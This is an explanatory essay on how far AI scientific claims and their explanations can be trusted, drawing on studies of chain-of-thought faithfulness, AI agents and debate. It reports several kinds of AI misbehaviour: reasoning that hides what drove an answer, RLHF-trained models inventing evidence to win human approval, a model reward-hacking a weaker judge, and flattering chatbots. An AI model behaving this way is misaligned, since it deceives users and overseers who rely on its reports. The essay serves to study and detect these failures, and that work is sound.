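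For mathematics and code, developers can check final answers automatically and reward the correct ones. This improves the answers, but the reward does not distinguish good reasoning steps from bad ones. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly answers "Mount Everest" after stating in its reasoning that Everest is in Arizona and is 3,000 metres tall. The study trained six models on two sets of factual questions and found that they memorized their own errors, recalling such false statements better after training had rewarded the answers that followed them. Later explanations could then repeat these errors as background facts.

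Models also tend to overgeneralize the claims they report. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. According to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, six of the ten systematically exaggerated what the originals claimed. A typical change was from "the treatment was effective in this study" to "the treatment is effective". The models were nearly five times as likely as human summarizers to generalize broadly. When the researchers told the models to avoid inaccuracies, the models overgeneralized nearly twice as often. Newer models in the study, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek, did worse than older ones, though Claude models did best. Chin-Yee suspects that the models learned this from scientists' own writing. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that the people who rate answers during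 training may prefer answers that sound widely applicable.

A broader claim is less likely to be true, but a model can defend it just as easily. "The impurity blocks ions in these samples" may be right while "this impurity blocks ions in sulfide electrolytes" is wrong, yet the model can cite the same measurements for both. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend prompts that make the model report findings indirectly and in the past tense, which reminds readers that the findings came from particular conditions.

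### Whether the explanation reports what produced the answer

The explanation may not show the chemist which data led the model to its answer. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reports what really determined the answer. But a model can also settle on an answer first and then write a sensible justification that played no part in reaching it.

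Researchers usually plant a hint to test whether a model's explanation omits something that influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again, adding, for example, that a professor favors option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the worst model acknowledged it 39.7% of the time and the best 89.9%. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are what most people read. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw reasoning, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the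 Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict whether a model would use a hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes' predictions were as accurate as those of another language model that had read the whole chain of thought. Some of what decided the answer was evidently in place before the reasoning started.

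In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava object that a chain of thought that never mentions the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because any short text must omit most of what happens inside a network. They tested this by sampling many chains of thought for the same question. With a hint from a professor, one small Google model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. But when they conveyed the hint through formatting or hidden metadata, extra attempts made little difference. Incompleteness therefore explains only some of the omissions. Even in those cases, the chemist will normally read only one explanation, and so could miss an influence that repeated sampling would reveal.

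Models can be unfaithful without any planted hint. Arcuschin and colleagues report that some models, when asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, argued coherently for "yes" both times. The rate of these contradictions reached 13% in one production model, compared with 0.37% in DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models are significantly more likely than other models to mention the cues that influence them, and suggests that training that uses fixed rules to reward correct answers encourages this. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts this kind of training gives models a reason to be faithful.

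Some researchers doubt that a model's written reasoning has much effect on its answer. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of open models in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) shows a chain of thought that points to option B, but the model answers D. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses the critical papers from 2025 and says that one prominent result from Apple came from a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have.

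The best evidence in favor of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a model says it ruled out heart disease because the patient is young, an observer can predict that it may answer differently for an older one. The researchers had other language models make such predictions with and without the explanation, and calculated

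gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, which counts as a gain of 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, the gain was between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. So the explanations contained some information about how the model decides.

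Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, also led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead into four men and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians, the model chose to swerve, again killing the men.

Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, conclude that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation of a model. Even if they are too pessimistic, the gain that Mayne and colleagues measured was in predicting the model's behavior, while the chemist wants to predict the electrolyte's. A model might faithfully report that it blamed the impurity because impurities are often the cause. That would be useful mainly because it would show how little the model relied on the chemist's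 data.

### Right results defended with wrong physics

Checking whether an explanation is right means comparing it with the world, or at least with a simulation whose physics is known. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) made this comparison for explanations from coding agents, which write and run their own analysis programs. The agents had a simulation of a light sensor buried in glacial ice, like those in neutrino detectors. An electron or a muon (a heavier relative of the electron) passes 10 to 25 metres from the sensor, and the simulation records when each photon arrives. The agents had to work out whether the arrival times alone could distinguish the two particles.

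Both particles produce Cherenkov light, which a charged particle gives off when it travels through ice faster than light does. A muon flies straight and emits this light at a fixed angle, so only a short stretch of its track shines directly at the sensor. The light from that stretch arrives in a sharp burst, and scattered photons and light from secondary electrons straggle in afterwards. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles whose light arrives spread over about 10 nanoseconds. A good measure is therefore the share of photons that arrive almost at once:

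f(W) = photons arriving less than W after the first photon ÷ all photons in the event

With W set to 1 nanosecond and the particle 10 metres away, f is about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. This measure also works at 20 metres. At 25 metres the sensor catches only about four photons per event, too few for a reliable answer from one agent's 50 simulated events. A more obvious measure, the standard deviation of the arrival times, is nearly the same for both particles at 10 metres.

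Eulig used four prompts and ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times with each:

- An open prompt posed the question and explained the simulation. None of the five agents chose the early-light measure, and three defended wrong physics.
- A five-step prompt required the agent to plan its plots, run the simulations, refine the plots, list what could be wrong, and only then conclude. None defended wrong physics, but four of the five abandoned timing measures, three of them for a simple count of photons. They had calculated the early share with windows of 5 to 200 nanoseconds, which are too wide to show the burst.
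- A third prompt supplied the formula and the physics behind it. All five agents reproduced the measure and noticed that it became unreliable at 25 metres.
- A misleading prompt stated, falsely, that electrons produce the larger share of early light. All five agents rejected this because of their data. Three went on to find a sound measure, and one defended a poor measure with wrong physics.

Eight more runs, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received every prompt once, produced three more cases of wrong physics. Two came from the five-step prompt, which had prevented the problem with Claude.

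All seven results looked right because each agent's method gave the same result when Eulig reran it on the data the agent had offered as evidence. The three agents with the open prompt had independently made the same mistake of measuring the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each event's own duration instead of within a fixed time. At 10 metres this gave 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents explained that the compact electron shower produces a sharper burst. But electron events contained about eight times as many photons, so a few late ones stretched the duration and left most of the others in its first quarter. By 25 metres the difference had vanished. Measuring the same events with a fixed one-nanosecond window shows that muons have the sharper burst.

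One agent rejected the false statement in its prompt and still failed. It chose the standard deviation, arguing that the geometry of a muon's track spreads its light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but its own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres and 6.52 for electrons. Someone who had watched it correct the prompt would have had good reason to think it was attending to the evidence, but would have been wrong about its choice of statistic, which was the part that mattered.

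In seven of the 28 runs, the agent was given the correct measure and its physics, and in another seven it offered no mechanism for its final choice. In the remaining 14, the agent had to find a measure and explained why it worked. Eight of those explanations were wrong, including the seven described earlier, where the result was right, and one where the result was also wrong. Eulig, who classified all the runs alone, presents the study as showing that such failures exist, and the sample is too small to estimate how common they are. But all 14 results came with a physical argument, so a reader could not have used the presence of one to identify the six runs whose explanations held up.

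Eulig's remedy is a regime-shift check, which uses the fact that a mechanism claim implies something about conditions nobody used to support it:

1. Take the agent's stated reason why its measure works.
2. Derive from it a prediction with a direction, such as "muons will have the larger spread at 10 metres".
3. Find or run data under those conditions.
4. If the prediction fails, have a person review the mechanism before accepting any claim that depends on it.

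This check caught four of the seven cases, and in all four the agent already had the data it needed. The other three agents, which had the open prompt, had been honest about the limits of their measure, so Eulig caught those cases by calculating the one-nanosecond share on the same events. That second check requires knowing the right measure in advance. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so catching all seven cases does not show how well the checks would do on new ones.

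Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. Suppose a right mechanism predicts the correct direction 95% of the time and a wrong one does so half the time, by luck. If the mechanism had a 10% chance of being right before the check, a pass raises that to about 17%, and a failure lowers it to about 1%. The chemist could run a version of this check on samples with larger grains, which have fewer boundaries between grains. If the impurity at those boundaries blocks the ions, conductivity should rise. Predicting how much it should rise would make a pass more informative, because a wrong mechanism would seldom get the amount right by luck.

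### Evidence that agents gather and do not use

Eulig's agents neglected contradicting numbers in their own output, and a much larger study found the same kind of neglect elsewhere. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, by Martiño Ríos-García, Nawaf Alampara and colleagues, reports, as noted earlier, that agents ignored evidence in 68% of recorded runs and revised a belief because of a refutation in 26%. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each in two kinds of scaffold, the software that prompts a model and connects it to tools.

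In four of the study's eight domains, the agent mostly had to carry out a known procedure: simulating molecules, building models of surfaces, predicting material properties by machine learning, and operating an atomic force microscope. A fifth, planning the synthesis of a molecule, took more strategy. In the other three, the agent had to form and test hypotheses to identify a molecule from its spectra, find which metal ions were in a solution, or work out a hidden circuit from resistance measurements. Agents scored nearly perfectly on some of the known procedures, but on the hardest versions of the spectra and ion problems, even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60%.

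To study the agent's reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step of a run as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment, and then mark which steps drew on which. On a sample of 25 runs, its labels agreed with human labels 95.7% of the time. In 53% of runs the agent stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it, and in 71% it never updated a belief. It used several independent tests on one hypothesis in only 7% of runs. It neglected evidence in 60% of runs on tasks where hypotheses mattered, compared with 82% on procedural tasks.

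Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains that these percentages come from 619 annotated runs out of more than 25,000, and that a run counted towards the 68% if the agent ignored evidence at least once. An agent that overlooked one result in ten would have a 65% chance of doing so at least once in a run with ten results. The 26% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many runs contained a refutation, since an agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to revise. The figures show that a report from such an agent may rest on less evidence than the agent gathered, but not that the agent disregarded most of it.

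Better scaffolds seem unlikely to solve the problem. In a statistical model of which runs succeeded, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%. The researchers also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps helped with procedures such as property prediction, but the agents improved at identifying molecules and ions only when they received almost the whole solution.

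Developers have since released stronger models than any in these two studies, and some of the failures may have become rarer. Science News says that agents built on reasoning models have not yet been tested on the benchmark, although GPT-OSS-120B is one of the reasoning models that Young tested. The evidence is mixed on how explanations change as models improve. Planted hints no longer reveal much about the strongest models, which, as Mayne and colleagues point out, have mostly stopped following them. Their own measure showed no clear improvement with size among the proprietary models. Ríos-García and colleagues found that stronger models proposed more hypotheses and collected more evidence, but connected them in much the same way as weaker models. They think developers will have to train the reasoning itself, and offer their test environments for doing so.

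A more capable model may well be right more often, which raises the base rate. If half of its claims about electrolytes were true, the chemist could start at 50%. A defence with the likelihood ratio of 1.06 would add only about 1.5 percentage points, so nearly all the chemist's confidence would come from the model's record. To test whether the model's defences had also become more informative, researchers could ask it to defend claims that experiments had already confirmed or refuted, without showing it the results, and count how often it produced a good defence of the true claims and of the false ones.

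## How well people and other models judge AI claims without a test

Before booking laboratory time, the chemist can ask a colleague who knows solid electrolytes, or another language model, to review the model's claim. The colleague may spot a mistake at once, and the other model will finish its review in seconds. The likelihood ratio of their approval determines how strongly it supports the claim. To measure that ratio, researchers need claims that have been independently shown to be true or false, which the largest study of expert opinion did not have.

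### What scientists like in an AI hypothesis

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) invited scientists to judge AI hypotheses derived from their own papers. The invitations covered 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted each paper's central puzzle and background facts, leaving out the paper's own hypotheses. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses, and each scientist received five to rate for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and willingness to adopt. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

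The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, rating them as less novel but more feasible and more probable. Some of this may be good judgement, because many of them had already tested their own hypotheses, and a similar one would be more likely to be right. But they were also more willing to adopt a familiar idea than an unfamiliar one with the same ratings. Highly cited scientists adopted fewer AI ideas, although they did not rate the quality of those ideas any lower.

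Nobody tested the hypotheses, so we cannot learn from this study how often ideas rated as probable are true. A high probability rating shows that an informed person found the idea plausible. The ratings are more useful as a guide to which ideas scientists would choose to work on.

Automated judges did not reproduce the scientists' ratings. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same instructions as the scientists, including a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the literature. No model's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on any dimension, and a correlation of that size accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the ratings. The models scored almost everything slightly above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores hardly helped. Existing automated methods did about as well as chance at picking which of two hypotheses a scientist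 had found more novel. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites related evidence that, compared with expert reviewers, models reviewing papers concentrate on technical validity and neglect novelty.

Human experts also often disagree with each other. In a separate set of conference reviews, two reviewers put a pair of papers in the same order only 61% of the time. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings. Its biology version picked the hypothesis that a scientist had rated higher in 69% of comparisons for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. So a model can learn experts' taste if it has enough examples, but it will also learn any flaws in that taste, because it has only the ratings to learn from.

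### Ratings before and after the work

Someone has to carry out an untested idea to find out whether its ratings predict anything. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* with ideas for improving language models' results through different prompts. The ideas came from an earlier study, in which experts wrote some and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the rest. Reviewers in that study scored the AI ideas higher without knowing which were which.

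For the new study, 43 researchers each received a randomly assigned idea on a topic they had chosen. Humans wrote 19 of the ideas and AI wrote 24. The researchers could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about the results. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

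| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished lower on all four, but with only 43 ideas, that difference could be due to chance. An idea's score before the work mostly predicted its score afterwards poorly. For the AI ideas, excitement scores from before and after the work were moderately negatively correlated.

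Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a project would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that their success was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", turned out to be little better than a basic prompt for empathy. These reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

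Some of the AI proposals also included studies that were too expensive to run. A reviewer was excited that one would have native speakers of several languages judge the outputs, but the researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead. Researchers replaced human evaluations in this way for six AI ideas and for none of the human ideas. Leaving those six out did not change the result.

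The scores given after the work are still opinions, but they are based on measured results. The study covers one narrow kind of research and a model that is now several generations old. Newer models may well propose ideas that hold up better, but reviewers would still be no better at telling from a proposal which ideas are good.

### How models persuade people of wrong answers

Questions with known answers let researchers measure how often people approve false claims. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this before and after training two small models for human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and they could run the program on their own test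 inputs.

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. In one version of the reading task, people approved 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. Since they could approve at most 100% of right answers, the likelihood ratio of their approval was at most 2.4 (1 ÷ 0.41) before training and 1.5 (1 ÷ 0.65) afterwards. Approval could therefore raise a claim's probability of being right from 10% to at most 21% before training and 15% afterwards.

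The trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence for wrong answers. Some of their faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. This is not surprising, since Wen and colleagues had found that evaluators mostly wrote simple tests, and in training had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest ones. Readers with more time would probably have caught more errors.

Jones and colleagues, whose models argued for assigned answers, also studied repeated conversations with the same model. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model, which the researchers allowed to make things up, argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the model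 argued against the student's own answer to a question the student had been unsure about.

The model persuaded 95% of the students it had always helped, 80% of those it had helped half the time, and 61% of those it had misled four times in a row. About 40% would have switched answers by chance, given how unsure they were. The students could tell that the unhelpful model was often wrong, but they thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely. Accuracy on the last question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after.

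When other experiments in the series left out the correct answers, a model's record did not significantly affect how persuasive it was. Jones and colleagues report that people who received feedback followed a helpful model 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without feedback, people followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time. People also followed a model more often than a human adviser (83% against 65%). Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

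The students discussed questions outside their expertise with a model instructed to persuade them, so the figures do not show how often ordinary chatbots mislead specialists. But the feedback in these experiments was a form of verification, and people needed it to learn which model to trust. A chemist who discusses many electrolytes with a model but never measures any is in the same position as the students without feedback.

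### When a second model helps

In these experiments people heard only one side. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, who could be a person or a weaker model. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer.

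*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people and weaker AI models on claims about little-known science and technology, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft. People chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single advocate instead of a debate, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

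Guessing would have scored 50%, so after the debate people did only modestly better than chance, though it corrected some mistaken beliefs. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting groups discuss the debate added nothing. People who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the total.

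The results for model judges were mixed. In the simplest version of the experiment, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Asking several copies of one model to confer may also do harm. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who disagreed with the majority gave up 16.5% of their right answers but only 8.6% of their wrong ones. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where such judges gave up 11.1% of their right answers and 27.8% of their wrong ones. A chemist who wants several models' opinions would therefore do better to ask different models.

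*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also reports that debate improved people's judgements of claims about COVID-19 more than consultancy did. The gain was largest, at 15.2%, for people who already held mainstream beliefs. Models that played the part of particular kinds of people judged debates correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves.

Results differ between studies partly because of what the judge can see. In several early experiments, debate helped because the debaters could quote relevant passages from a text the judge had not read. The advantage shrank when the judge had the text too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate still helps a judge who can see everything. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer,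 and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct.

Debate improved the judge's decisions in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the judge approved fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, without rejecting many more right ones. Two things were true of the successful pairings:

- The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.
- The judge checked the critic's objections, for example by working through an input on which the program supposedly failed, instead of just summarizing them as testimony.

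Neither condition held in the other two pairings, where judges did less of their own checking after hearing from a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the second condition makes sense regardless, because an objection gives the judge only another argument unless someone checks it. Most of the benefit came from a single independent critique, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier work in which critiques by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems.

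Debate may be more valuable during training, when a model has many chances to learn what its judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to get the judge to approve wrong answers, much as the models in the 2024 experiments had learned to do with people. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained the model to act as a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before.

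Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it. Training on answers checked against the correct ones reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between training with a judge alone and training with the correct answers. The critic helped only because Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length.

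All these studies used questions that somebody could already answer. A critic can point out that the chemist's samples also differed in grain size, or that the model misread a table, and the chemist can check both. But if nobody has made a sample without the impurity, neither side in a debate knows what testing it would show. Elasky and colleagues also leave open whether their findings extend to fields where a program cannot check the answer.

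*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes another approach, in which the model's persuasiveness plays no role. A user accepts a model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often it lets a false claim through. If that limit is 20% and the checks are independent, a false claim will pass three of them at most 0.8% of the time. Because a model's replies can influence which question comes next, each check's limit must hold regardless of what the model has said before.

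### Chatbot users who believed they had made a breakthrough

Some people have spent weeks with a chatbot developing what they believe is a major discovery. In September 2025 eggsyntax, a member of the forum LessWrong, warned in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* that far more people had been fooled this way than had made real breakthroughs. Typically, the user has never published research in the field and has had a long conversation with the chatbot, or uses one that remembers earlier conversations. The theory often combines subjects such as physics, mathematics, AI and consciousness, and uses words like "recursive", "fractal" and "quantum". The chatbot may tell the user that they are not crazy, or even that their doubts are a sign the theory is valid.

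Such users are not necessarily mentally ill. *A tentative top-level ontology of people believing false things due to LLMs*, by the same writer, distinguishes distorted thinking, which mostly affects people already at risk of mental illness, from ordinary false beliefs. Many people know that ChatGPT is important but have never heard that it makes things up. If it tells them they have made a discovery, they can believe it without distorted thinking.

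The warning proposes three checks:

1. Give a written account of the idea to a leading model that has no memory of the earlier conversations, and ask for a critical assessment without saying whose idea it is. Decide beforehand how much weight the answer will get. Do not take the criticism back to the original chatbot, which will probably explain it away.
2. State a specific, quantitative hypothesis, design an experiment that could show it to be false, publicly record the prediction and the planned analysis, and run the experiment.
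3. Write the shortest and clearest account possible, with links to the data and the recorded prediction, and ask other people for comments.

The writer says the second check matters most, but exempts pure mathematics from it. In that field, the proof checkers described earlier can do much of the same checking.

Several readers doubted that the first check would work. One tried it on their own essay, which they called crank-flavored and which argued that aging extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised the essay extravagantly, GPT-5 was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the reader's own opinion. The writer conceded that the suggested prompt was imperfect, and told another commenter that they planned to stop recommending Gemini because it slipped into flattery too easily even with that prompt. All these models are now old, but the user is still asking one untested judge to correct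 another.

Another reader thought people should engage with a model's specific criticisms instead of deciding beforehand how much its verdict would count. The writer answered that people who have been fooled have usually had plenty of feedback on details, and that they find it easy to dismiss an unwelcome verdict unless they have committed beforehand to how much it will count.

A commenter named Charlie Steiner raised a more basic objection to the second check. He argued that plenty of good science does not begin with a hypothesis and end with an experiment. Scientists also build instruments, collect observations, explain existing results, or find a simpler theory that makes the same predictions as the current one, and they may leave the experiment to somebody else. Steiner would instead ask whether the person knows the state of the field and has done the hard work of making the idea useful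 to other scientists. For most supposed breakthroughs, he added, that work would still include making the idea precise and comparing it with existing data.

The writer largely agreed, but feared that people who had been fooled would assume any exception covered them. That seems a fair reason to give beginners strict advice, but it doesn't make the advice a good definition of science. Under the definition used here, checking a prediction against new observations would count as an experiment anyway.

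Other commenters pointed out that an idea can pass every check and still interest nobody. One commenter who reviews conference papers often sees results that are correct but uninteresting.

Another commenter could not understand how anybody could be wrong about a breakthrough in computer science, since someone who thinks they have a faster sorting algorithm can simply run it. The commenter then remembered once believing that they had solved P = NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. They had found a way to turn hard logic problems into easy ones, and only later realized that the easy problems were not equivalent to the hard ones.

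## Checks that need no new experiment

The commenter who once believed they had solved P = NP found the mistake without an experiment, and errors in many AI claims can be found the same way. Before the chemist takes weeks to make a sample without the impurity, someone can check the model's numbers against the data, ask whether chance would produce the same pattern, and compare the explanation with known physics. If the claim is mathematical, a computer may be able to check the whole proof.

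| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing to sources | A statement, and the data or papers behind it | Whether they support the statement | Errors in the sources, and better explanations of the same data |
| Null model | A reported pattern and its data | How often chance does as well | Causes, and quirks of that one dataset |
| Simulation or theory | A claim and a set of accepted equations | Whether the claim agrees with the equations | Whatever the equations leave out or get wrong |
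| Formal proof | A theorem and its proof in a formal language | Whether the theorem follows from the axioms | Whether the theorem says what people meant |

### Tracing statements to data and sources

Kosmos is an AI scientist made by the company Edison Scientific. A user gives it a dataset and a research objective, and it analyses the data and searches the literature for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Every statement in its reports links to the code or publication it came from. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) say in *Kosmos*, the company's announcement, that this makes the reports fully auditable.

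A link shows where a statement came from, but someone still has to check whether the statement is right. In the system's technical report, *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to judge 102 statements from three Kosmos reports without seeing the original code or citations. The scientists redid the data analyses and ran their own literature searches. They found 79.4% of the statements accurate: 85.5% of those about data, 82.1% of those about the literature, and 57.9% of the interpretations, which combined several results into a conclusion.

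The only counts that fit these percentages are 47 of 55 data statements, 23 of 28 literature statements and 11 of 19 interpretations. With only 19 interpretations, their true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The scientists also judged interpretations by an easier standard. They had to assume that the surrounding report was correct and decide only whether the conclusion followed reasonably from it, so a reasonable conclusion from a wrong number counted as accurate. If the two kinds of error are independent, an interpretation of a single data result has only about a 50% chance (0.855 × 0.579) of both starting from a correct result and following reasonably from it.

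The rejected statements show what this kind of check can catch. In a study of how cooling protects mouse brains, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between two substances in the mice kept warm. A scientist who redid the analysis found that the agent had apparently mixed up the values for some mice, and that the real correlation was weak and not significant. In another statement, Kosmos used correct numbers but concluded too much from them. The share of polyunsaturated fats in one group of membrane lipids was 0.310 in the cooled mice and 0.300 in the warm ones, and Kosmos interpreted this as an adaptation that could protect cell membranes. The reviewing scientist objected that the difference might be too small to matter, and that untreated mice fell in between, at 0.306.

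A correct result can still be weak evidence for a mechanism. In a study of type 2 diabetes, Kosmos searched several databases for links between five genes near one DNA variant and 12 proteins that might regulate them. It found one significant link, covering two of the genes, and used it in its proposed explanation of how the variant protects people. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect, was 0.042. A reader could check the code and find no mistake. But searching several databases gives a fair chance of finding a p-value below 0.05 somewhere, even if none of the proteins regulates any of the genes. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos did badly on interpretations because it tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable.

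### Comparing a finding with chance

A null model shows what results chance alone would produce. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, used null models to audit three hypotheses from Kosmos about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They recalculated the statistic behind each hypothesis, then repeated the calculation thousands of times with randomly chosen genes:

empirical p-value = random choices that did at least as well ÷ all random choices

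The first hypothesis was that cells with a stronger DNA damage response before radiation would show a stronger response from p53, a protein that switches on other genes when DNA is damaged. Nusrat and Nusrat averaged the activity of five damage-response genes before radiation and compared it with the rise in activity of nine p53 target genes six hours after radiation. Only four cell lines had complete data. The rank correlation was −0.40, on a scale from −1 (opposite order) to 1 (same order), so lines with higher scores tended to respond slightly less. Of 10,000 random sets of five genes, 75.6% produced a correlation at least that far from zero.

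Nusrat and Nusrat call this hypothesis refuted, which is a little too strong, because four cell lines could hardly have supported it either. Four items can be ranked in 24 orders, and 18 of those (75%) give a rank correlation of 0.40 or more in either direction. Even a perfect correlation of 1 or −1 would occur by chance 8% of the time (2 of the 24 orders), which misses the usual 5% threshold. The audit does establish that Kosmos had presented a pattern indistinguishable from noise as an interesting discovery.

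Kosmos also generated the claim that the activity of two genes before radiation predicts how strongly breast cancer cells react. The data for this claim covered 16 cell lines. The gene OGT had a correlation of 0.23 with the response of a group of genes that radiation suppresses, and 34.1% of random genes did as well or better. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 with the response of a group that radiation activates, and only 0.39% of random genes did as well or better (p = 0.0039). Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a well-supported discovery.

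The remaining hypothesis was that the average activity of 12 genes could predict when prostate cancer would return after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. In data from 248 patients, this signature had a concordance index of 0.613, so it picked which of two patients would relapse first about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 1.7% of 5,000 random signatures did as well. But Nusrat and Nusrat also found that each additional point on the signature multiplied the risk of relapse by 2.46, and that 37% of random signatures had an effect at least that large.

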